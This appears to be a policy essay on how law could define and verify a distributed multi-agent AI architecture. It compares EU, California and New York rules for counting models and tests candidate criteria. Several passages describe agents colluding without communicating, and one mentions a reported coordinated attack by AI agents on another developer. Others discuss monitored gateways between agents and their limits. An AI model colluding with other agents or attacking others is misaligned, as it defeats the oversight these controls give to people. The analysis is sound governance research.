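# Defining and verifying a distributed AI architecture for regulatory purposes

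## What it means for an AI system to be distributed, and why a regulator might ask

A distributed AI system divides its work among several AI agents. The agents may be separate products from different companies or one program running several times under different names, and people call both arrangements distributed. This ambiguity does little harm in engineering, but it matters when a law treats distributed systems differently from single ones. Someone then has to decide which systems count as distributed, and the affected companies will prefer one classification over the other.

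An architecture-based rule bases duties or exemptions on how a company has built an AI system, not on what the system can do. Some researchers argue that advanced AI would be easier to govern as many separate agents than as one general system, and such a rule is the obvious way to turn their argument into law.

Engineers also use "distributed" for any computation that runs on many machines at once. Almost every large AI model meets this definition because it could not be trained on a single chip, so the definition doesn't help distinguish one system from many.

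### Models, agents and orchestrators

A model is a trained neural network, a program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output. It stores what it learned in training as weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next, so anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. Developers usually train a general model first. They or their customers may then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. An agent's base model is the trained network it runs on, and many agents can run on the same one.

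An agent is a model together with its instructions, memory and tools, acting in steps towards a goal. Newport describes the mechanism in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* An ordinary program sends the model a prompt that describes the task and the results so far and requests the next action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to its record and sends another prompt. The agent is therefore largely a loop around a model. One model can serve many loops at the same time, so a thousand agents may all use the same set of weights.

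Definitions of "agent" vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty widely used products, uses four criteria instead of choosing one definition. A product had to do most of a task without supervision; pursue a high-level goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions; have write access to a computer and some choice of tools; and handle vague requests and new tasks. None of these criteria concerns the model's weights. Nearly all of the products run on models from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so the thirty agents rely on far fewer than thirty models.

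A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or results. Many such systems have an orchestrator, the program or agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, sends agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A then writes the summary. As the paper notes, the group can produce a financial analysis that no single member could.

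### The case for many agents

The idea that general capability need not sit in one machine is older than today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued against the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind-like agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Drexler expected a growing stock of services that each perform a bounded task, along with others that coordinate them and develop new ones. A superb translation system, for example, might need to draw on history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is to take in one text and put out another, and a developer who optimises it for quality and efficiency has no reason to give it plans about the world. With enough such services, including ones that build more, the collection could do whatever a general agent could do without any single part having to be general.

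The safety benefit comes from the divisions between the parts. Engineers can test a component on its own, limit the information that reaches it, control what it retains, and use one system to check another. Drexler specified that this checking requires diverse and independent systems. Against the single-mind picture, he cites the argument that agents with shared knowledge and objectives might converge until they were in effect the same agent. They could then no longer check each other. This matters more now than it did in 2019, because the easiest way to create several agents today is to run several copies of one model.

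Drexler also expected structure to arise from composing components, not from partitioning a unitary system, which is what a company does when it divides one general model into labelled roles. Even for well-structured services, he saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warned that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

In a more recent version of this argument, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any task humans routinely perform, might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that route work to one another. They reason that individual agents have uneven skills, and that a frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialised ones. The first reason is weaker now, because they put most models' limit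 on software tasks below three hours, and single agents are well past that. The second still holds. The improvement in single agents is awkward for regulators, because a company that no longer needs to split a system to get the work done is freer to split it for legal reasons.

The claim most relevant to regulation comes in their discussion of controls on runaway capability. A multi-agent system, they write, may "prove to be a more governable substrate" than a singular AGI, because overseers could regulate the messages and transactions that pass between agents instead of having to align an opaque process inside a single system. One proposed control is a firewall between kinds of agent, so that an agent that runs code cannot directly call an agent with access to data and has to go through a slow, monitored gateway. In the financial example, D's request to B for more filings would go through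 this gateway, where somebody could inspect it and stop it.

This claim is hedged (the full phrase is "may potentially prove to be"), and it depends on the agents operating in a controlled market with tamper-proof logs, automatic circuit breakers and a cryptographic identity that links each agent to a legal owner. Tomašev and colleagues concede that many of these measures do not yet exist in developed form. Splitting a system into agents does not provide any of them. Their main worry is also different: an AGI that emerges unplanned from a network of many parties' agents. They give less attention to systems that a developer makes modular on purpose, reasoning that such a developer could build in safeguards. A law that gave credit for the number of agents in one company's product would therefore rely on their conclusion without most of the assumptions that support it.

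Groups of agents also create problems that single agents do not. Agents may collude, possibly without communicating. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by observing the market. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, add that an agent will sometimes meet what is effectively a clone of itself and sometimes an agent that another company built to serve other interests. Even if every agent in a group is aligned, meaning that it behaves in accordance with human values, the group as a whole may not be.

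Responsibility is also spread across the agents, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands". If B fetches an outdated filing, C copies a wrong figure from it and D extrapolates, perhaps no single agent is fully to blame for the bad report. Tomašev and colleagues suggest corporate law as a precedent, where the firm is liable as a single legal entity. That seems sensible, but a regulator who follows it will treat the group as one entity for liability, which seems inconsistent with a rule that rewards the group for consisting of many agents.

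The agents in a distributed system may be copies of a single base model, which a regulator would probably count as a weakness. Tomašev and colleagues list this among the advantages that digital agents have over human organisations, because it reduces misalignment within the group. Copies may well coordinate better, but by Drexler's reasoning they are also poor checks on one another. A gateway that blocks messages between two copies does not remove a disposition that both already have.

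*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) argues instead for outlawing large swarms of agents, because humans can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". This rule would also depend on architecture, but a company would gain by describing many agents as one system, whereas under a law that favours distribution it gains by describing one system as many. Describing many agents as one would sometimes be fair. After a coordinated attack by OpenAI agents on another AI developer, Hugging Face, the safety researcher David Scott Krueger compared swarms to bee colonies in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* and suggested that a colony may be better viewed as a single mind. Counting the agents in a group does not settle whether it acts as one agent, which is a separate mathematical question.

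### One financial report, four builds

Tomašev and colleagues do not specify what agents A to D run on. The system could be built in at least four quite different ways with the same four roles, tools and finished report.

- In the copied build, one base model runs under four sets of instructions. Each role has its own tools, but there is only one set of weights.
- In the fine-tuned build, a developer takes one base model and trains four versions of it further, say on search sessions, company filings, programming and project planning. The weights now differ, though all four descend from the same network and keep much of what it learned.
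- In the jointly trained build, four models begin separately. Someone then trains them together for one shared reward, a score that the training procedure pushes upwards, such as a grade for the finished report.
- In the independent build, four unconnected companies make and run the four models, and a public protocol (a published standard for messages between programs) links them.

A customer would have trouble telling these apart, because each takes one request and returns one report. A progress display reading "searching" or "analysing filings" would also look the same in each case. Drexler expected a full set of services to include one that presents a seamless interface to all the rest.

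The builds differ in who controls them. The company behind the copied build can change all four agents at once by replacing the base model. In the fine-tuned build, the company can retrain C without changing D, but a change to the common base model would reach all four agents once the company repeats the fine-tuning. In the jointly trained build, whoever set the shared reward has shaped all four models, regardless of who owns them under the contracts. Nobody can change every part of the independent build, but A divides the task and decides whose results to use, so the company that runs A has more say over the report than the other three.

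The builds also fail differently. Suppose a filing states revenue in thousands of dollars, and the base model tends to read such figures as plain dollars. In the copied build, C makes the mistake and A, which checks C's work with the same weights, is likely to repeat it, so the report is wrong but appears to have been checked. Fine-tuning may remove the tendency from C, or it may leave it in all four. In joint training, the reward depends on the report, so C could keep giving the wrong figure as long as A has learned to multiply it by a thousand. The system would work, but its parts would depend on each other's quirks, and replacing C with a more accurate reader would break it. In the independent build, A is more likely to catch the error because a different company's model may not share it. The new weakness is that one company can update its model overnight, and the other three may not find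 out until the reports go wrong.

The claim that no single agent could write the report also needs qualifying. In the copied build, D cannot search because nobody gave it a search tool. With B's and C's tools and the right instructions, D could probably do the whole job. The agents lack access rather than ability, and a company can grant or withhold access in an afternoon.

Products on sale often mix these features. One example from the index by Staufer and colleagues is HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot supplies the platform, the customer configures the agents, and every agent runs on OpenAI's models. Neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls or can fully see the other's contribution. Control is therefore spread across several firms, while the base models come from one. Similarly, four vendors could sell a system together while each renting the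 same base model. The system would have separate firms behind it, like the independent build, but the same underlying weights throughout, like the copied build. Staufer and colleagues warn that such shared dependence creates single points of failure through outages, price changes and lapses in safety.

Support for a public protocol is also weak evidence that a system is distributed. Of the thirty products in the index, twenty support the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and six, all business platforms, support the Agent2Agent protocol for communication between agents. Copies of one model can use either protocol as easily as unrelated agents can.

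A monolithic system is one whose parts work as a single unit because of how its makers built, trained or direct them, whatever they call the parts. The clearest example is a mixture-of-experts network, despite its name. It contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and a router that activates only a few of them for each small piece of input, which saves computation. The experts have no instructions, tools or tasks of their own. Developers ordinarily train them and the router together as one network, and an expert removed from it would be useless on its own. A company could therefore truthfully tell a regulator that its product consists of numerous specialised experts under a router, even though the product is a single model.

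The mixture-of-experts network belongs at the monolithic end of the scale and the independent build at the other. The builds in between are harder to rank. The jointly trained models have more separate origins than the fine-tuned ones, yet their behaviour may fit together more tightly. Their ranking depends largely on whether a rule is meant to address common control, common weights or common failures. A decomposition is nominal if a company divides a system into separately labelled parts without making them independent in the respect that matters. The copied build is the cheapest way to do this.

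### Whether any law already does this

No AI law in force appears to require a distributed architecture or to reward one. The EU's AI Act, among the broadest of these laws, neither requires companies to build a system out of many agents nor exempts those that do. A sector-specific code or a smaller jurisdiction could have such a rule that has gone unnoticed. The regulatory measures in Tomašev and colleagues' paper are proposals, and so is Davenport's ban.

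For now, the question concerns rules that people might write and existing rules that never mention distribution but depend on how models and systems are counted. If a legal duty begins when one model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) passes a threshold, somebody has to decide whether the fine-tuned build contains one model or four.

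## How AI law now counts models and systems

The fine-tuned build would probably count as one model under EU law if one company did all the fine-tuning, but the same weights could count as four if four outside companies each did a large amount of it. This difference comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which give the Commission's interpretation of the EU's AI Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models.

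### Systems and models in the AI Act

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately, and many AI products contain both. An AI system is a "machine-based system" that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. A model is a component of a system. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

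This definition does not limit how many models a system may contain, so the financial-report product could be a single system in all four builds. Agents B, C and D might each be a system too if each has its own interface. The number of systems has little effect on the duties that apply, because these depend mainly on how a system is used. A system that helps officials control a border can carry heavy duties whether it contains one agent or forty, while one that summarises company filings probably carries few.

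According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), duties for models depend instead on capability. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission uses an indicator and expects a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while a model below the compute threshold still counts if it proves to be general.

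This limits what a company can achieve by giving agents narrow job titles. Agent C, the document reader, would fall outside the definition if its developer had trained a model that could only extract figures. In the copied build, C is the general base model with its own instructions, so it is still general-purpose. It would probably remain so after modest fine-tuning on filings, although someone would have to test the fine-tuned model.

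The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. For a large language model of the ordinary dense kind, which uses all its weights on every input, the Commission's guidelines give an approximate formula:

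training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are essentially the weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. The model's provider (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

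A provider may argue that its model doesn't deserve the classification, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission won't accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. This seems to prevent the provider of a distributed product from arguing that a very capable model is harmless because each copy has only a few tools and a monitored gateway separates the copies. Those restrictions may still help the provider meet its duty to reduce risk, but they would not remove that duty.

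According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* lists the model's autonomy and use of tools among the relevant factors. This power applies to individual models, not groups of them. The Commission could perhaps argue that a model's impact includes what it achieves alongside other models, but this would be a new use of the power.

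### When further training makes a new model

Developers usually modify a model after training it. They may fine-tune it, merge it with other versions, or compress it by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation). They may also use distillation, in which a new, usually smaller model learns to reproduce another model's outputs. The European Commission acknowledges that these practices make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins, so it interprets "model" broadly.

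The count starts from the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives a model its general abilities. Any later development by the same provider, or on the provider's behalf, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models", whether it happens before or after the model goes on sale. On the most natural reading, a company that trains four specialist models from one base model has therefore still made one model, even if it hires a contractor to train them.

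It is less clear how to add up the compute when development branches. Suppose the base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the company spent another 1.5 × 10^24 on each of the four specialists. Each specialist's total, including the base model, is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If all four are one model, however, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. The rule about later development supports the higher figure. Under the guidelines, providers should also count compute that contributed to "the model's capabilities", and a company could argue that D's training in programming contributed nothing to C. The Commission gives no example with parallel branches.

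Different rules apply when an outside company modifies the model. It becomes the provider of a new, modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a base model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, an outside company would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and the Commission expected few companies to reach that threshold when it wrote the guidelines.

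Outsiders often don't know how much compute went into the original model. If they can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original model has systemic risk. A company that exceeds the applicable limit when modifying such a model becomes the provider of another model with systemic risk and must itself notify the Commission. Its technical documentation only needs to cover the modification.

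These rules make the number of models depend on who does the training. An outsider who modifies a model using half the original compute probably creates a new model, while the original provider could do the same work without creating one. That is reasonable if the aim is to find a company to hold responsible, but it is a poor measure of independence, because giving the second model a different owner doesn't make the two models better checks on each other.

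It is also uncertain who counts as an outsider. Many companies fine-tune a model through an online interface while its original developer keeps the weights. The Commission would decide case by case who had modified the model, and control over the weights may be an important factor. Within a corporate group, the company doing the training counts as an outsider only if it is distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. A separately registered subsidiary that trains agent D at its parent's request would probably not qualify.

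### What goes into the compute total

An annex to the guidelines defines what providers have to count. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission starts from the broad principle that providers count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes any compute that directly updated the weights. The details mostly concern compute that somebody used elsewhere.

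Providers have to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model has generated, if the data isn't publicly accessible. This includes the compute for material they discarded. If a model wrote 100 samples and the developer trained on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. Publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

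When a developer merges trained models, for example by averaging their weights, or starts a new model from existing weights, the compute behind the earlier weights also counts toward the new model's total. This rule is the closest the Commission comes to adding up separate models, and it applies only when the weights end up in one network. If the models stay separate and an orchestrator passes messages between them, neither this rule, the rule on later development, nor the rest of the annex requires adding their compute together. Four unrelated models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore stay under the threshold, although their combined compute is well above it.

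A provider can leave out several other items:

- compute for purely diagnostic work, such as evaluating the model
- exploratory experiments that contributed only through what people learned from them
- the training of a "parent" model from which the developer distilled the new one
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores another model's answers during training.

The exclusion for parent models could matter a good deal to a company with a reason to split its product. The company could train one very large model and distil four small ones from it. The small models would inherit abilities from the large one, but its training compute would not count towards their totals. Compute used to generate private training data with the large model would still count. The company might say that this is just how efficient small models are made, which is often true. The Commission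 lists distillation among the techniques that blur the edges of a single model, so it could treat the large model and the small ones as one model if the same provider made them all. The text allows that reading but does not require it.

The annex also does not directly address joint training. In the jointly trained build, the four models learn together, and A learns from text that B writes. This text looks like private synthetic data, so the compute B uses to write it arguably belongs in A's total, though the compute used for B's earlier training does not. A developer might go further and describe B, C and D as auxiliary to A. That description seems doubtful when all four are part of the finished product, but the annex does not define "auxiliary".

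A mixture-of-experts network is easier to classify. It comes from a single training run, so it counts as one model under the Commission's approach. The compute total depends on the operations the developer actually performed, so an expert that the router leaves idle for a token adds almost nothing for that token.

A company can't avoid having a model counted by building it into a product. A provider that builds its own model into its own system has duties for both. The Commission also treats a model as on the market if the company uses it internally in a process essential to a service for others. An orchestrator that customers never see would usually meet that description.

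### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly to simplify it and give companies more time. The changes affect systems more than models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendment neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose models. The amendment also appears not to have changed how those models are counted.

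The Act treats some systems as high-risk because they are safety components of a product. Under the amended approach, whether a system has a safety function depends on its intended purpose "as determined by the provider", so a provider's description can affect the legal category of its own system. If an architecture-based rule accepted the provider's description in the same way, a provider could very easily satisfy it by dividing a system in name only.

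In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Raising it would release some of them from the strictest duties, but it would also make it easier for developers to keep each part of a split system below the threshold. The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers the July 2025 text, so the guidelines also seem to be unchanged.

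### California and New York

California's SB 53 also starts from the single model, but its threshold is ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (broadly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The total for each version in the fine-tuned build therefore includes the base model's compute, even if the developer gives that version a new name.

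The statute aggregates only revenue. Its heavier duties apply to frontier developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so a company can't get below the threshold by dividing its income among subsidiaries. The statute has no matching rule for compute. Four separately trained models therefore remain four models even if one company owns and operates them all.

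The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. A small model could therefore fall within the law because of its parent model. The EU guidelines, by contrast, allow the provider to leave out the parent model's training.

### Agents and the boundary between model and system

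According to the European Commission, "AI agent" has no legal definition in the Act and is not a separate category. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and an interface, so it will usually be an AI system, and the rules for systems and models both apply. *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the Act's definition might not capture what agents do autonomously. By May 2026 the law firm ECIJA was telling clients, in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), that the Act fully covered agents. The Commission still describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

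The word "agentic" adds further confusion. The Commission observes that people sometimes use "agentic AI" for more sophisticated arrangements of several agents, but it does not adopt this usage as a definition. That is sensible, because how independently a program acts and how many programs there are can vary separately. One agent that works for a day without supervision is highly agentic, while four agents that each carry out one fixed step may hardly be agentic at all. If a law defined "agentic" by the number of agents, the company behind the copied build could enter or leave the category by adding or deleting a set of instructions.

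Turkey's data protection authority, KVKK, distinguishes agentic AI from multi-agent systems. According to Egemenoglu's *Approaches Of Turkish And International Authorities To Agentic AI* (2026), KVKK's March 2026 guidance characterises agentic AI by stronger goal-orientation, autonomy and interaction with the environment, and introduces multi-agent systems only when the range of tasks grows. A regulator interested in distribution would need this distinction to ask about the number of agents and their independence without first deciding how autonomous they are.

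The terms "model" and "system" are not much clearer. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues searched 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and these often defined a model only by its relation to a system. Most of the official definitions go back to work by the OECD. Sun, Parker and colleagues say that changes to the OECD's frameworks over time made the ambiguity worse.

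The boundary has already mattered in disputes. Clearview AI built a facial recognition product using as many as three billion images. When regulators objected that it violated people's privacy, the company replied that its recognition algorithm was neutral and technically separate from its database of facial data. Clearview continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case isn't evidence that the company's argument works.

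Italy's data protection authority ran into a related problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures. These changed the system, but what the model had learned from the data may have stayed in its weights. Similarly, a regulator can change every interface and instruction in the copied build of a distributed product without changing the one model on which all four agents run.

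Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. ("Architecture" here means the design of the network, not the arrangement of agents.) This distinction is clearer than the Act's. An agent's instructions and permissions would seem to belong to the system, so new instructions wouldn't produce a new model. The proposal separates models from systems, but a rule about distribution also has to separate one model from another.

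### Counting the four builds

The table applies these definitions to the financial-report system. The last column is based on a literal reading of the definition by Sun and colleagues, and the entries for the fine-tuned build are based on the assumption that one company did all the training.

| Build | Models under the EU guidelines | Models under California's SB 53 | Models as parameters plus architecture |
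|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | One | One | One |
| Fine-tuned | Probably one | Up to four, each carrying the base model's compute | Four |
| Jointly trained | Four | Four | Four, or arguably one larger network |
| Independent | Four | Four | Four |

All three approaches count the copied build as one model despite its four sets of instructions, and renaming the copies would not change that. The same applies to four vendors that rent one base model and sell a system together. Under the EU guidelines, there is still one model with one provider, and the vendors are at most providers of systems.

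The definitions count the fine-tuned build differently because they serve different purposes. The Commission wants one company to remain responsible for a model as it develops. A definition based on parameters identifies four distinct sets of numbers, which is accurate but shows little about how much they have in common. The difference matters less under California's rule, at least for the threshold, because the base model's compute counts towards every version.

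In the independent build, each of the four companies is responsible for its own model, and the company that sells the finished service may be the provider of the system, which fits the facts reasonably well. The jointly trained build also counts as four models because each had its own large pre-training run, even though they may no longer work with anyone else's models. If the developer had trained all four together from the beginning, the argument for one model would be much stronger. The count therefore depends on when joint training starts, and a developer who wants four models can start it later.

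## Criteria a legal definition could use

Counting models shows who is responsible for which weights, but not whether the agents in a product are separate enough to justify different legal treatment. To decide that, a legislator needs a property that separate agents have and a single system disguised as several lacks. Writing on engineering, economics and AI liability suggests six candidates: separate control, replaceable parts, separate goals, separate memory, separate weights and separate training. A company can satisfy any one of these with a product that is still a single system in another respect.

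### Who can change or stop the agents

Company and tax law already have tests of common ownership, but for AI agents, practical control probably matters more than legal ownership. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none can act on the whole system alone. In open environments, agents interact over public infrastructure that has no central authority.

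A definition based on the first tier could read: *a system is distributed if no organisation, together with its affiliates, can by itself change, restrict or shut down all of its agents.* This correctly classifies the independent build as distributed, since none of the four companies can control the other three models. It also treats the copied build as a single system.

A system could meet this criterion even if all its agents ran the same open-weight model, which anyone can download. If four unconnected companies each ran a copy on their own computers, nobody could change or stop all four agents, but the agents would tend to make the same mistakes. The criterion would also exclude a system of four unrelated models bought and run by one company, even if those models were good at catching each other's errors.

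### Parts that can work alone

Engineers faced a similar problem in large military and civil projects. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) proposed two criteria for distinguishing a true "system of systems" from one large system with complicated parts. Operational independence means that the components could still serve useful purposes of their own if the system were taken apart. Managerial independence means that the components' operators actually acquire them separately and keep them running for purposes outside the larger system.

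Maier's main example of a system of systems is an air defence network of radars, missile batteries and command centres. The network qualifies if no single authority buys or commands everything, but not if one owner runs it all and removes the redundancy that lets each part work alone. The International Space Station is an intermediate case. Different national agencies developed its components, but the whole assembly depends on one Russian component to stay in orbit.

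SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an engineering reference work, credits Maier with five "characteristics (not criteria)", including geographical distribution. Maier's 1998 paper would be a better starting point for a legislator. It describes operational and managerial independence as criteria, and it rejects geographical distribution as a way to classify systems because an integrated air defence system can fit on one warship.

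The independent build passes both of Maier's criteria if the four companies also serve other customers. If C's developer exists only to supply A, its managerial independence is doubtful. The copied build fails the managerial criterion but easily passes the operational one, because each agent runs on a general model that could do useful work alone.

AI agents easily pass the test of operational independence, and here the analogy with older engineering fails. Maier reasoned that a system of systems always costs more than a single system built for the same purpose, because its parts duplicate each other's abilities. That extra cost made independence a fairly credible sign that somebody wanted the parts for their own sake. Copies of a base model duplicate all of each other's abilities at almost no extra development cost, so their operational independence is only weak evidence that anybody wanted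 them for their own sake.

The managerial criterion can also be read in more than one way. Maier included "directed" systems, in which a central manager runs the whole for a common purpose but the parts can still operate alone. He distinguished these from collaborative systems, whose managers cannot compel the parts, and virtual ones, which have no central manager or agreed purpose. IEEE's *Systems Of Systems* adds an "acknowledged" type, with recognised objectives but limited central authority. A company that sold its four agents separately as well as together might claim to have a directed system. It would fail Sommerville's stricter test in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, which requires separate organisations to manage the parts according to their own policies. A statute that borrowed Maier's test would have to choose between these readings.

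### Strong links inside, weak links between

The space station's dependence on one component suggests a criterion that has nothing to do with owners: whether someone could take out a part and put in another. A possible wording is that *an unrelated agent that follows the published interface can take over any one role, without retraining of the others, and the system's results stay within a stated margin.*

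The theory behind this criterion comes from Simon's 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. Many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Inside, walls with good but imperfect insulation divide the building into rooms, and thin partitions divide the rooms into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will reach nearly the same temperature within hours, while the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at almost one temperature.

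The table gives Simon's figures for two of the rooms, A and B. Each number is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference, and a zero means they share no wall.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A2** | 100 | – | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| **A3** | 0 | 100 | – | 0 | 2 |
| **B1** | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 100 |
| **B2** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 | – |

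The links inside the rooms add up to 300 and the links between them to 6, so only about 2% of the total crosses the wall. As a result, each room behaves almost independently of the other over a short period. Over a long period, each room responds only to the other's overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens.

For agents, each agent is a room, and its model, memory and tools are the cubicles. The numbers then measure how far a change in one component alters what another does. The independent build resembles the table, because C's notes strongly affect C's next step but A receives only the finished figures. In the jointly trained build, A may have learned to correct C's misread figures, so the link between the two models is strong and replacing C breaks the report. The jointly trained build is therefore a single system under the replaceability criterion,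 but not under a count of models.

The copied build is a counterexample to the criterion, because another company's document reader could easily replace C. Simon's building also shows why weak links are not enough. Its outside walls let no heat in, so one room can affect another only through the wall between them. Agents that share a base model can behave alike even if they exchange nothing, just as two rooms facing the afternoon sun warm up together even if no heat passes between them.

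Another difficulty is that an orchestrator has strong links to every other agent in all four builds. Simon met the same problem in economics, where consumption is strongly linked to most industries, and had to adjust the theory for it. Simon also did not specify ε, the small number that limits the strength of links between parts, and the number of parts depends on it. In chemistry, an ε just below the strength of the bonds inside molecules divides matter into molecules, while a lower one leaves larger units intact. A law would have to fix ε, and companies would design their products so that the links fall just below it.

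### One payoff or several

Agents can be easy to replace and still all work towards the same end, so whether they share a goal is a separate question. Economists address it by distinguishing teams from games. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. All members of a team share one payoff, while in a game in general each player has its own, and these payoffs can conflict.

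Suppose a report is worth 10 if C has double-checked its figures and 6 if not, and checking costs 1. In a team, everyone's payoff is the report's value minus any cost of checking, so C checks, because that gives 9 rather than 6. Now suppose C belongs to a separate company, which receives a fifth of the report's value and pays the whole cost of checking. The company gets 1 if C checks (2 minus 1) and 1.2 if C does not, so the company would rather C skipped the check. The two cases have the same agents, messages and information, and differ only in the payoffs.

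A definition could require that *at least two of the agents are trained, instructed or paid to pursue results that can conflict.* The jointly trained build correctly fails this test because its agents share a reward. The independent build normally passes because each company has its own revenue to protect.

Counting models as one system when they share a goal can produce errors in both directions. Two copies of one model that negotiate for opposing clients would count as separate systems because their instructions conflict, even though any blind spot in the weights affects both sides. It would also be odd to call four unrelated models one system just because they all aim at an accurate report.

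A model's goal can also differ from the reward its developer set, because the model may generalise from training in ways that nobody intended. Rewards, instructions and contracts are therefore only evidence about goals, though they have the practical advantage of being written down.

Separate memory is not a sufficient criterion either, because a group can have divided information and still share one goal. Team theory largely studies such groups. A definition could require that *no agent can read another's memory or working records except through logged messages.* This would exclude a version of the copied build in which all four agents write to one shared notebook, and the independent build would pass if each company kept its own records. But the company behind the copied build could meet the requirement with little loss by giving each agent a private notebook. The four agents would then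 be a team with divided information, still running on one set of weights.

### Weights and training history

Separate weights would be the easiest criterion to write down: *no two agents run on the same set of weights.* The copied build fails this test, but the smallest change to the weights is enough to pass. A developer could fine-tune each copy for a few minutes to get four different sets of weights. A developer could also reorder the units within a layer and rearrange the connections to match, which moves the weights around without changing any output. Requiring a minimum difference between the sets of weights would therefore not help much, unless the requirement concerned what the models do.

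A criterion based on training could require that *no two agents' models descend from a common trained model, and none was trained on a reward that depended on another's output.* The first condition rules out the fine-tuned build, which the weights criterion does not, and the second rules out the jointly trained build. "Descend" would have to include distillation, which passes on abilities without copying weights.

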